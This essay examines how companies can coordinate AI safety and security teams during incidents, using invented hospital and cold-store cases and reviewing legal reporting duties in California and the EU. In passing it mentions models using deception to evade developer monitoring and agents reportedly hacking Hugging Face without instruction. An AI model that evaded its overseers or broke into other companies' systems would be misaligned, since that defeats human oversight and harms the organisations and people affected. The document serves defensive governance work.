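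Kriaa and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*, distinguish four relations between safety and security measures. The sewage works with the tampered dosing table could have all four:

| Relation | Meaning | Example at the sewage works |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | One measure works only if the other does | A minimum dose protects the fish only if intruders can't change the minimum |
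| Reinforcement | One measure helps the other | A log of every dose helps find both faulty pumps and intruders |
| Conflict | One measure weakens the other | Locking an account after three wrong passwords stops an intruder, but can also stop the operator correcting a dose |
| Independence | Neither measure affects the other | Encrypting payroll records doesn't affect the railing around a tank |

The distinction can save time during an incident. If two measures are independent, the security team can change its own measure without asking anyone. If they conflict, both teams need to agree, as they did before disconnecting the dosing assistant. If they are dependent, somebody has to check one when the other fails. The relation can also change. For example, encrypting sensor readings may not affect safety until the processor gets so busy that an alarm arrives late.

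### Evidence from practice

There is little direct research on how well safety and security teams cooperate. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) describes earlier work in which the researchers read four years of safety practitioners' online questions and answers and interviewed one expert. They observed that practitioners lacked a standard way to integrate safety and security activities. People who post online may have more problems than those who don't, so this doesn't show how common the difficulty was.

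Staffing can also make joint work difficult. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) describes safety and security groups that often work in separate places, with a large, established safety team and a small security team. The security engineers may be unable to attend every meeting that a joint analysis needs. At many AI companies, the safety team could be the smaller one and have the same problem.

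A safety team without security expertise may become too confident in its own argument, according to the paper. Training can reduce this risk. Packt's *Establishing a foundational understanding of functional safety and cybersecurity*, from a handbook for the car industry, recommends that each team learn the other's terms, concepts and general methods, but doesn't call for either to become fully expert in the other's field.

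Security standards haven't ended poor communication in the car industry. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, interviewed experts from six car manufacturers and found that divisions handling different parts of a car's cybersecurity communicated unclearly and produced risk assessments that were hard to compare. The interviews weren't about safety and security teams, but those teams work in two different fields and are unlikely to find comparing assessments any easier.

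None of these sources measures whether coordination between safety and security teams prevents injuries. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without coordination, or follow a company before and after a change in how its teams coordinate. The case for copying these industries therefore rests mostly on the logic of their methods and on a few incidents.

### What carries over to AI

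AI teams can use damage scenarios before they know how an attack might work. For the hospital's medication assistant, one scenario is "suggests double the dose of a blood thinner". Safety staff can rate how badly this would hurt a patient, and the security team can look for ways an attacker could cause it, such as altering a guideline or stealing a password. If an intruder later changes a guideline, the teams will already know which prescriptions to check first.

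The FDA's rule about fixes also applies. Suppose a new filter stops hidden instructions from reaching the assistant but also blocks one in 200 legitimate questions. If staff ask 600 questions a day, about three go unanswered. This may be harmless when a pharmacist is available, but dangerous at night when a nurse is working alone. To choose between the flaw and the filter, the hospital needs to know how likely an attack is and what a nurse does when the assistant refuses to answer.

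Other parts of these methods depend on the product having a defined use. A pacemaker's manufacturer can list most of the ways the device could fail, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't write a complete list of damage scenarios. The hospital and the welfare office can each write a shorter list for their own use, but they have to update it when staff start using the assistant for something new.

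Cars and medical devices also have regulators who can demand evidence and order a recall. The FDA's guidance covers software that is itself a medical device, so it might apply to the hospital's assistant but wouldn't apply to the same model at the welfare office. Even a strong regulator has limits. The FDA could approve the pacemaker update but couldn't make patients get it.

Another problem is that AI models change often. Dantas and colleagues consider it impractical to repeat a car's whole security certification after every update, and note that changing one line of code in an aircraft can cost millions of dollars. They propose redoing only the parts of the assessment that a change affects. An AI team can do this when it changes a password rule or a database permission. But when a developer retrains a model to ignore hidden instructions, the model's answers about drug doses may change too.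 A hospital using the model would have to repeat its dosing tests, even if the release notes mentioned only a security fix.

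## Proposed ways to organise the two teams

Suppose a company runs the medication assistant for several hospitals. A security analyst sees an intruder editing the drug guidelines that the assistant reads. The analyst wants to leave the intruder's account open for an hour to find out what else they can reach. A safety specialist wants to switch the assistant off now, because a patient could get the wrong dose during that hour. They already have the same information, so sharing more won't settle the disagreement, and somebody has to decide whether to switch the assistant off immediately.

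Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that an effective response depends on clearly defining who has the authority to take disruptive actions, such as disabling an application. A company with two teams must therefore decide who receives reports, who declares an incident, who can stop a model and who resolves disagreements.

There are at least four ways to organise the two teams. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend parallel teams under one AI risk function. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes two response plans within one company. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, widens the security team's procedures to cover AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Lin and colleagues want to bring both fields together in unified risk management. The table shows how much each source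 specifies.

| Arrangement | Who receives a report | Who declares an incident | Who can stop a model | Who settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel teams | The model's maker, who assigns it to a team | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Two response plans | Staff using the safety plan, through several channels | Not stated, though the safety plan has a procedure | Unnamed response teams can contain an incident | Not stated |
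| Security-led response | Incident responders | An engineer, with an incident commander accountable | An engineer, with an incident commander accountable | The incident commander, by implication |
| Unified function | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the security-led arrangement names a role that could settle a disagreement between the two teams during an overnight incident. A company that chose any other arrangement would have to decide for itself what belongs in most of that arrangement's row of the table.

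### Parallel teams under one risk function

Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for security and safety. This seems to contradict their warning that managing the two separately will leave risks unidentified, make coordination ineffective and damage the organisation's finances and reputation.

The two statements are compatible if specialists work in separate teams with their own methods and both teams answer to one AI risk management function. Sidhpurwala and colleagues support this reading when they write that the separate processes "must roll up" under AI risk management. Their warning would then be about companies where nobody oversees both teams.

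This resolves the contradiction but doesn't help the analyst and the safety specialist. A risk manager who reviews both teams' cases every month may notice that the same hospital keeps appearing, but can settle an argument on a Saturday night only if they are on call and have the authority to overrule both teams. Sidhpurwala and colleagues criticise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for not explaining in enough detail how security and safety workflows fit together, but their own recommendation also lacks that detail.

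The best reason to keep the teams separate is that they need to talk to different people. Security work usually involves a fairly small group of cybersecurity experts, AI developers and deployers, whereas Sidhpurwala and colleagues want ethicists, policymakers and the public to help with safety hazards. A security team can limit knowledge of an unpatched flaw to a few people, but not if every case goes through a team that regularly consults outsiders. Parallel teams are also easy to set up, because an existing security team can keep its procedures.

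However, parallel teams may exchange information only when someone thinks of it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest assigning each report to either the safety team or the security team. A report that looks like an ordinary intrusion could therefore go to security and never reach anyone who knows about drug doses. A shared record would fix this, but the risk function would also need to appoint a duty lead who can overrule either team. Without one, the analyst and the safety specialist would probably each call their own manager, and the managers would disagree over the same question.

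### Two response plans at OpenAI

OpenAI says it maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. According to its framework, staff may learn of a possible AI safety incident from automated monitoring, colleagues, users' support tickets, regulators, the press, or reviews of activity on and off the company's platform. They follow the safety plan to decide whether it is an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". Response teams then investigate the root cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident if necessary.

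The framework describes the cybersecurity plan in one sentence, which states that it "may cover certain cybersecurity incidents that are reportable". It doesn't explain how an incident passes from one plan to the other, whether both can run at once, or who leads if they do. The "appropriate internal teams" may well include security, and the plans themselves may contain detailed rules for this, but nobody outside the company can tell from the framework whether the two plans work together. OpenAI also expects its approach to evolve, so the plans may have changed since May 2026.

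The altered drug guidelines would probably fall under both plans, because an intruder got in and a patient could be hurt. Staff might start with the cybersecurity plan if the first sign was a suspicious login, or with the safety plan if it was a nurse's support ticket about a strange dose. The company could then have two leaders who rate the same incident differently. OpenAI lists round-the-clock incident response among its security measures but doesn't mention it when describing the safety plan, so a safety specialist may not be on duty overnight.

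The Safety Advisory Group, one of two bodies with an oversight role, makes recommendations that inform OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's systemic risks. Outside experts may help the group assess whether a proposed deployment is safe. The group can also propose changes to the framework, as can other senior staff, including the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness and the chief information security officer.

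The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI presents important framework changes to this committee for oversight, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. For more on how it governs deployment, the company refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework, a separate document on severe risks.

The framework doesn't give the advisory group or the board committee a role during a live incident, which is reasonable because neither is likely to meet within the hour. They could still require the two plans to share a rule and ask for evidence that staff follow it.

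The clearest link between incidents and safety work comes after an incident has happened. OpenAI says its risk assessments may draw on investigations of serious incidents. It also says it could update its published report on a model if a serious incident undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks. The people who assess safety could therefore learn from an intrusion, but perhaps too late to help the patients it affected.

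These risk assessments mainly cover very large harms. The framework's definition of systemic risk covers severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Wrong refusals at the welfare office cost applicants £480,000 a month, so their losses would take well over a century to reach $1 billion. The safety plan is broader and may cover such a case, but OpenAI doesn't say who would work out what happened to the applicants.

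A separate safety plan is useful when there is no intruder. If an assistant learns to mark down applicants who write poor English, staff still have a procedure to start and a severity rating to assign. Each plan can also use definitions and deadlines that suit its work. The main danger is that an incident covered by both plans ends up with two leaders, or with none because each team expects the other to lead. A short rule could prevent this, for example that whoever starts a plan leads the incident until a handover and calls the other plan's duty officer within 15 minutes. OpenAI may already have a rule like this.

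Amazon also seems to handle security and AI safety incidents separately. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, it has round-the-clock security operations centres and separate protocols for reported AI safety incidents. The paper reviews the published safety and security frameworks of eleven developers. About half describe a dedicated way to respond to and investigate incidents, and only four explicitly describe how staff can escalate concerns or blow the whistle. These figures cover only what the companies publish, and their internal procedures may go further.

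### Security-led response

CoSAI wrote its framework for security teams, but its summary includes many incidents that don't involve an attack. It lists performance failures, security vulnerabilities, misuse, and "Ethics, Fairness & Bias Incidents", which cover algorithmic bias, decisions that nobody can explain, and harm to users or society. A security team that took on the whole list would do much of the safety team's work.

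The more detailed list that follows is narrower. It covers what CoSAI calls "AI security incidents", sorted by whether they affect data, models, deployment, infrastructure or interactions with users. Only one entry covers bias. It concerns outputs that are unacceptable in some regions or cultures, and its example involves someone exploiting those differences. The assistant that marks down poor English fits the summary but has no obvious place in the detailed list.

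The framework also has an example table of responsibilities. In the version below, the responsible person does the work and the accountable person answers for it.

| Activity | Incident commander | AI engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Investigate the technical cause | Consulted | Responsible and accountable | Informed | Informed |
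| Take a model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate with outsiders | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |
| Write the final report | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Consulted |

CoSAI's first table has no safety role and doesn't list harm assessment among its activities. The commander consults a lawyer about taking a model offline but doesn't have to ask anyone how that would affect the patients. A second table, on maintaining response playbooks, gives roles to security staff, IT staff, developers and product managers, but not to safety staff. CoSAI's suggested response team consists of engineers, data scientists, security analysts, lawyers, communications specialists and "business stakeholders". A hospital pharmacist might count as a business stakeholder, but would take part only if someone thought to invite them.

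CoSAI tells responders to consider "patient/customer impact" when they decide how urgent an incident is. It also says a repaired model should pass tests for bias and meet fairness thresholds before it returns to full service. The table doesn't show who should judge that impact or choose those thresholds.

CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection has no step for finding the people affected by an incident. Software scans users' messages, retrieved documents and the settings of AI agents for known malicious text. If it finds some in a retrieved document, the next step is to filter the document or apply stricter checks to it. The last steps are to alert the security operations centre and record the incident in a register. At the housing office, these steps could have dealt with the PDF while leaving 300 families with the wrong score. The playbook is only a sample, so a company could add a step for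 finding the people affected.

Security-led response is still the most practical choice for many organisations. A hospital or a city office may have a security team but nobody whose job is AI safety. Security staff are used to emergencies and know how to preserve evidence, and a single commander can make a decision in seconds. CoSAI wants security staff to practise responding to AI incidents in quarterly discussion exercises.

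But the commander may make the wrong decision. A commander who has spent years tracing intruders may keep watching this one, because the benefit is familiar and the risk to a patient is hard to judge. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, criticises researchers for proposing fragmented measures, some adapted from conventional security operations. It argues that responders also need to consider who or what had authority to make decisions, and to be able to switch to manual work while keeping essential services running.

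CoSAI tells organisations to adapt its table of roles, so they can add a safety lead who is accountable for the harm assessment. If the safety lead is only "consulted" about taking a model offline, the incident commander can overrule them and leave it running. The safety lead needs the authority to stop a model that could hurt someone, but the commander can remain in charge of everything else.

Security-led response also needs a way for ordinary people to report problems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites an analysis in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. CoSAI includes user complaints and staff reports, but whoever reads them has to recognise a possible intrusion.

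### A unified function

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent but argue that companies should manage both within one framework. They recommend integrated incident response, monitoring for both dangerous behaviour and signs of intrusion, and tests for both safety and security failures. Safety engineers, cybersecurity experts, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists would work in the same teams as AI developers.

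The proposal doesn't specify whether these people should share a manager. A "cross-functional" team could be a permanent department or a group that meets weekly and has no power to stop anything, so merging the two teams is only one way to carry out the proposal.

The case for merging the two teams is strongest when one team's fix creates a problem for the other. Lin and colleagues note that training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. Explaining more about how a model works can help people find mistakes but also show attackers where the model is weak. Lin and colleagues also describe a cycle in which fixing a safety flaw opens a new security hole, which then needs another fix. A single team could test each change for both kinds of problem before release and receive all reports in one inbox.

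A merged team might be less likely to hear a second opinion, though. Suppose it has 40 security engineers and three safety specialists, and its director has promised to restore the assistant by Monday. The specialists may find it hard to insist on another week of dosing tests, especially if the director also decides their promotions. Lin and colleagues also stress that the two fields use different methods, and a merger wouldn't give staff expertise they lack, such as knowledge of drug doses.

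The company could reduce this risk by letting the safety lead take objections directly to the board. It could also have the teams share the inbox and the incident commander but keep hiring and professional standards separate. This arrangement would be a lot like parallel teams with a duty lead, and would probably handle the Saturday incident the same way.

### Writing down who decides

The reporting lines may therefore matter less than a few rules about authority. For the medication assistant, these could be:

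- Either team can declare an incident.
- Either team's duty officer can switch the assistant to its fallback if someone could get hurt before the teams agree.
- Both teams have to approve turning it back on.
- A named executive settles other disagreements within 15 minutes, and the assistant stays on its fallback until then.

Under these rules, the safety specialist can switch the assistant off after telling the hospitals to use printed guidelines. The analyst can keep the intruder's account open if it can't reach anything else that affects patients. This lets them protect patients and keep watching the intruder, although the analyst could learn less than they hoped if the intruder notices that the assistant has stopped.

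The rules will also cause some unnecessary shutdowns, so the company should record how often each team stops the assistant and what happens on the wards while it is off. If one team stops it every week for harmless glitches, staff may start looking for ways around the rules.

### Red Hat's proposals for hazards

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a central, neutral committee to handle disagreements between a company and an outsider who thinks its model is dangerous. The committee would give each confirmed safety hazard a Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE) number, much like the CVE numbers that security teams use for software flaws.

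The person who finds a hazard would first report it to the model's maker. If the maker agreed, the committee would assign the hazard a number. If the maker disagreed, the reporter could appeal to an "adjunct panel". Each accepted hazard would have an entry in a public database, and the maker would issue a safety advisory for it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues say they draw heavily on earlier work by Sven Cattell and colleagues, including for the panel. They also attribute to that work the argument that CVE doesn't suit AI hazards, partly because reports of problems such as bias have to be statistically valid.

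Suppose a model's maker promises in its documentation that fewer than 1% of the model's answers will be insulting, and a reporter submits 40 insulting answers. If the reporter collected them from 10,000 attempts, the rate is 0.4%, which is within the promised limit. The panel could ask the maker for data to check whether the model had exceeded that limit.

That test works for accidents, but an attacker might be able to trigger the insults at will. The panel would need a security specialist to check for this.

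The panel would also have to earn reporters' trust. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest starting it with members of the committee that assigns the numbers, so the same people could be involved in a decision and the appeal against it. The panel and the maker would decide together whether the maker's data was too sensitive for the reporter to see, which means a reporter could lose a case without seeing the evidence. Sidhpurwala and colleagues do require each body to be neutral or to represent vendors and reporters well.

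Sidhpurwala and colleagues also suggest exploring a Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX) format, which would tell customers whether a hazard affects them. They want customers to learn how it affects their own use so that they can correct bad decisions or harm. A HEX notice would record where the hazard entered the model, its status and the reason for that status, such as "guardrails_in_place". The welfare office could use such a notice to start looking for people it had wrongly refused.

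An attack could lead to a CVE number for the vulnerability and a CFE number for the resulting behaviour. Sidhpurwala and colleagues don't propose a way to link the two, so a safety team looking up the CFE might not learn that attackers had been causing the behaviour. A cross-reference in both databases would fix this. Neither number would be much use in the first hours of an incident, because reporters and makers can take weeks to agree that a hazard exists.

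### A sharing centre

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) lets companies in the same industry warn each other about threats. Finance, energy and healthcare already have such centres, and Gekker and colleagues suggest creating one, or an equivalent body, for AI. If an intruder altered one hospital supplier's guidelines, the centre could warn other suppliers to check theirs. Members would also share near misses and AI-specific failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already coordinates some leading AI companies, but Gekker and colleagues find gaps in its membership and in how deeply it covers security.

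Gekker and colleagues held a workshop where 14 participants refined and scored possible priorities for the agenda, and seven other experts judged how difficult each one would be. The cost-effectiveness measure weighs a priority's importance against the effort needed and how much others are already doing.

| Priority | Rank for importance | Rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | 2 | 6 |
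| Incident response frameworks and playbooks | Outside the top 10 | 3 |

A small group of experts thought incident sharing was important and response playbooks were good value, but their rankings don't measure how well either would work. The experts were ranking priorities for AI security, so a company can't use the results to decide whether its next hire should be a security analyst or a benefits specialist.

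Three of the authors have a commercial interest in the agenda because they work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies. Irregular's researchers also helped design the study. The paper discloses this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The conflict is most direct for the recommendations on testing and audits. It is less obvious how Irregular would profit from an incident-sharing centre.

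The US government's AI Action Plan calls for its own version of this, an AI-ISAC led by the Department of Homeland Security that would share threat information across critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that this would serve industries that use AI but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models. It recommends including those developers, along with data centre operators and national security agencies. Companies would contribute incident reports, new attack methods and early warning signs, and agencies would provide intelligence about attackers.

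A centre built around threats might miss information that safety teams could use. Suppose one supplier finds that pharmacists stopped 12 of 14 wrong prescriptions and that the other two came from night shifts. Other hospitals would want to know this before choosing a fallback, even though it isn't information about the intruder. Gekker and colleagues want to include operational lessons, which could include such findings. Members would still need legal protection for honest reports and rules to keep patients' details private.

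### Adoption and testing

OpenAI says it maintains its two plans, but it hasn't published evidence of how well they work together. No named company says it maintains any of the other three arrangements. CoSAI's governing board approved the coalition's framework, so it is official guidance, but the approval doesn't show how many companies follow it. Red Hat's 2024 paper presents parallel teams, CFE numbers and the two outside bodies as proposals, and says that HEX needs more research. Lin and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and don't report a trial of it.

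Sidhpurwala and colleagues give two examples of security practices that spread without much compulsion: encrypted web connections, and digital signatures that show who produced a piece of software. Free or simple tools made both easy to adopt. They doubt that AI safety will spread as easily, because making a model safer can mean holding back its capabilities. This is less of a problem for coordination during incidents, since adding a safety lead to the on-call list doesn't make the model less capable.

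Gekker and colleagues want studies and exercises to validate response playbooks before organisations adopt them widely. A company could start with an unannounced exercise based on the Saturday incident, run under its current rules. It could then give the safety lead authority to stop the model and run another exercise of similar difficulty. Each time, it would measure how long the teams took to protect the patients and count how many of the wrong prescriptions they found. Two exercises wouldn't prove much, because staff might improve with practice alone. But if nobody called the safety lead in the first exercise, the company would know to fix that before a real attack.

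## Legal reporting duties that need both teams

A real attack may also start a legal deadline for reporting it to a government. Some of these deadlines depend on facts that neither team can establish alone. In California, for example, a company has to report the theft of a model's weights if someone is hurt as a result. The security team can prove the theft, but it has no way of knowing whether anyone was hurt.

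### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies it to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have to report any "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies the model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
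2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

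The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights in March. In June, a woman in Fresno collapses after a fake online pharmacy's chatbot tells her to take four times the safe dose of a painkiller. The security team can show that someone took the weights, and a doctor can show that she overdosed. Linking the theft to the overdose also requires evidence that the chatbot ran on the stolen copy, rather than on one of the many models anyone can download, and that she followed its advice. The security team might be able to match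 the chatbot's answers to the stolen model, but only if the safety team has found the woman and the chatbot.

Until someone makes that connection, the developer may have nothing to report. The theft in March isn't a critical safety incident under the first item, because nobody has been hurt, so California may not hear about it unless the developer discloses it voluntarily. If the chatbot only takes people's money, the first item never applies. The Act's whistleblower section has a wider definition that includes damage to property, but that definition only helps determine which employees the section protects.

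The 24-hour rule has a similar gap because, read literally, it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a thief is about to use stolen weights to hurt someone for the first time, the first item doesn't apply yet.

The state's form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to identify the people affected. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can report incidents through the same portal, so the woman's family could report the chatbot incident before the developer knew about it.

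Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports the state's position that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet the Act's reporting threshold. A break-in at another company is reportable only if it injures someone, causes a catastrophe or involves the deception in the fourth item. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI later asked the state to amend the Act to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Because this change would add a duty to monitor rather than a duty to report, it might not have made the hack reportable by itself.

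*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The same problem may arise in New York and Illinois, where, according to the report, the Act has inspired similar frameworks.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act counts an event as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition would cover a badly polluted river, which California's first item leaves out. The Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models.

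Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that decides who gets welfare benefits. Providers report to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened, according to the law firm Freshfields. They must report immediately once they have established that the system caused the harm or probably did, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. They have at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, and less time for deaths and critical infrastructure.

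Article 73 also restricts the investigation. Before telling the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A security team that wants to retrain a tampered model to see whether the fault goes away should therefore work on a copy.

Most of these reports are not required yet. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Some details may also change. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that, in draft guidance from September 2025, the Commission proposed that sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, should report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73. A water company might then report dead fish to its usual regulator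 and a discriminatory billing system to the AI authority. Its safety team would therefore have to identify the type of harm before the company knew where to report it.

Article 55 already applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but the Act doesn't set a number of days.

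The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, though it is voluntary and providers can comply with the Act in other ways. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day limit applies even if no one is hurt, so the theft in March would have had to be reported to the Commission by the following week.

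A company that hasn't signed the Code might dispute this, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. It could argue that a theft with no further consequences isn't serious enough to report.

Signatories also need both teams to complete their reporting. They have to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the Code, an incident is resolved when the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A security patch alone wouldn't meet that definition if the people affected still needed help.

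### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, both hardware and software. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and any actively exploited vulnerability. Freshfields notes that these duties apply to products already on the market. An AI model might fall under the Act as part of a covered product, such as a factory machine.

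According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the Act requires an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later. These reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and usually to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, at the same time.

According to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, a vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. If an AI agent exploits a flaw without a person telling it to, a lawyer could argue that there was no malicious actor. The manufacturer might still have to report a severe incident, because that duty depends on the effect on the product's security, not on motive.

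The manufacturer doesn't need to know whether anyone was hurt before it sends an early warning. It also has to tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The safety team can help with this, because users may need to know whether to leave the building as well as which update to install.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Fact needed from security | Fact needed from safety |
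|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, access to weights | Unauthorised access results in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Someone accessed, changed or copied the weights | A person died or suffered an injury because of it |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | What an attacker changed, if there was one | Type of harm and its likely link to the system |
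| Code of Practice, cybersecurity | Serious breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The breach and how it involved the model | None to start the clock; the report should include any known harm |
| Code of Practice, other harm | Disruption of critical infrastructure; death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 days; 10 days; 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Whether tampering affected the model's output | Who or what suffered, and the likely link to the model |
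| Cyber Resilience Act, vulnerability | Active exploitation | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available | CSIRT and ENISA | Reliable evidence of exploitation | None to start the clock |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Severe effect on the product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report within a month | CSIRT and ENISA | Effect on the product | None to start the clock |

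### A break-in at a cold store

In this invented case, a large AI developer is subject to California's Act and has signed the Code. It also sells a server cabinet that runs its most advanced model on a customer's premises. A cold store in the Netherlands uses the cabinet to advise technicians on its ammonia refrigeration system. An intruder exploits a flaw in the cabinet's update software, copies the model's weights and replaces them with an altered version.

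| Dutch time | What the developer learns or does | Effect on the deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 November, 09:00 | The weights in the cabinet don't match the official version. | None yet, because a failed update could explain it. |
| Monday 11:00 | The security team finds evidence of the break-in and the copying. | Cyber Resilience Act: warning due Tuesday 11:00, notification due Thursday 11:00. Code: breach report due Saturday. |
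| Monday 16:30 | The cold store tells customer support that an ammonia leak put a technician in hospital on Sunday. He had asked the assistant whether a pipe was empty. | Code: injury report due 17 November, since a link is reasonably likely. California: the 15 days may have begun. |
| Tuesday 08:20 | The security team finds the altered weights at a second cold store. A safety engineer learns that staff there are about to open a pipe, and phones to stop them. | California: the 24-hour limit may apply, if Sunday's injury makes this a critical safety incident. |
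| Tuesday 10:30 | The developer sends its early warning about the flaw. | It meets the first deadline by half an hour. |
| Wednesday 14:00 | An inspector finds dead fish in a canal where firefighters' water carried the ammonia. | No new deadline, but the Code report should now include environmental harm. |
| Thursday 10:15 | The developer sends the full notification. | It meets the second deadline. |
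| Friday 15:00 | Given the technician's readings 50 times, the official model warns about the pipe every time. The altered one calls it empty 41 times. | The developer has good evidence of the cause. |
| Friday 17:00 | The developer sends the AI Office one report on the breach, the injury and the fish. | It meets both Code deadlines. |

The first two cybersecurity reports were due before Friday's test, while the developer still couldn't explain why the technician had been hurt. It would have missed both deadlines if it had waited for the harm assessment. The safety team's work was still urgent, because its phone call on Tuesday may have prevented a second injury.

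California's deadline is less clear because the Act doesn't define "discovering" a critical safety incident. If the developer discovered it on Monday afternoon, when it knew about both the break-in and the injury, its report is due on 17 November. If discovery requires good evidence that the break-in caused the injury, the report is due on 21 November, but reporting by the 17th is safer.

### Incentives to classify narrowly

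These definitions could encourage companies to describe incidents as narrowly as possible. On Monday evening, a lawyer might suggest that the developer call the break-in a "product security issue" and ask the safety team not to contact the hospital yet. The developer would still have to send its cybersecurity reports, but if nobody investigates the injury, it could claim that it never discovered a critical safety incident under California law.

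So far, there is little evidence about how often this happens. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office about an incident known as "RubyGems" but hadn't filed a formal report. It also reports that the AI Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. OpenAI may have concluded that this incident didn't qualify. It did report a different incident, involving its agents' use of a German wiki, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face hack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

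Early provisional reports should reduce the incentive, because a company doesn't have to commit to an explanation that may prove wrong. The Code asks signatories to report what they know and record what is still unknown, and they can leave the root cause analysis out of the first report. Its preamble also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. At the cold store, "an altered model may have contributed to an injury; we are testing this" would have been enough for a first report on Monday.

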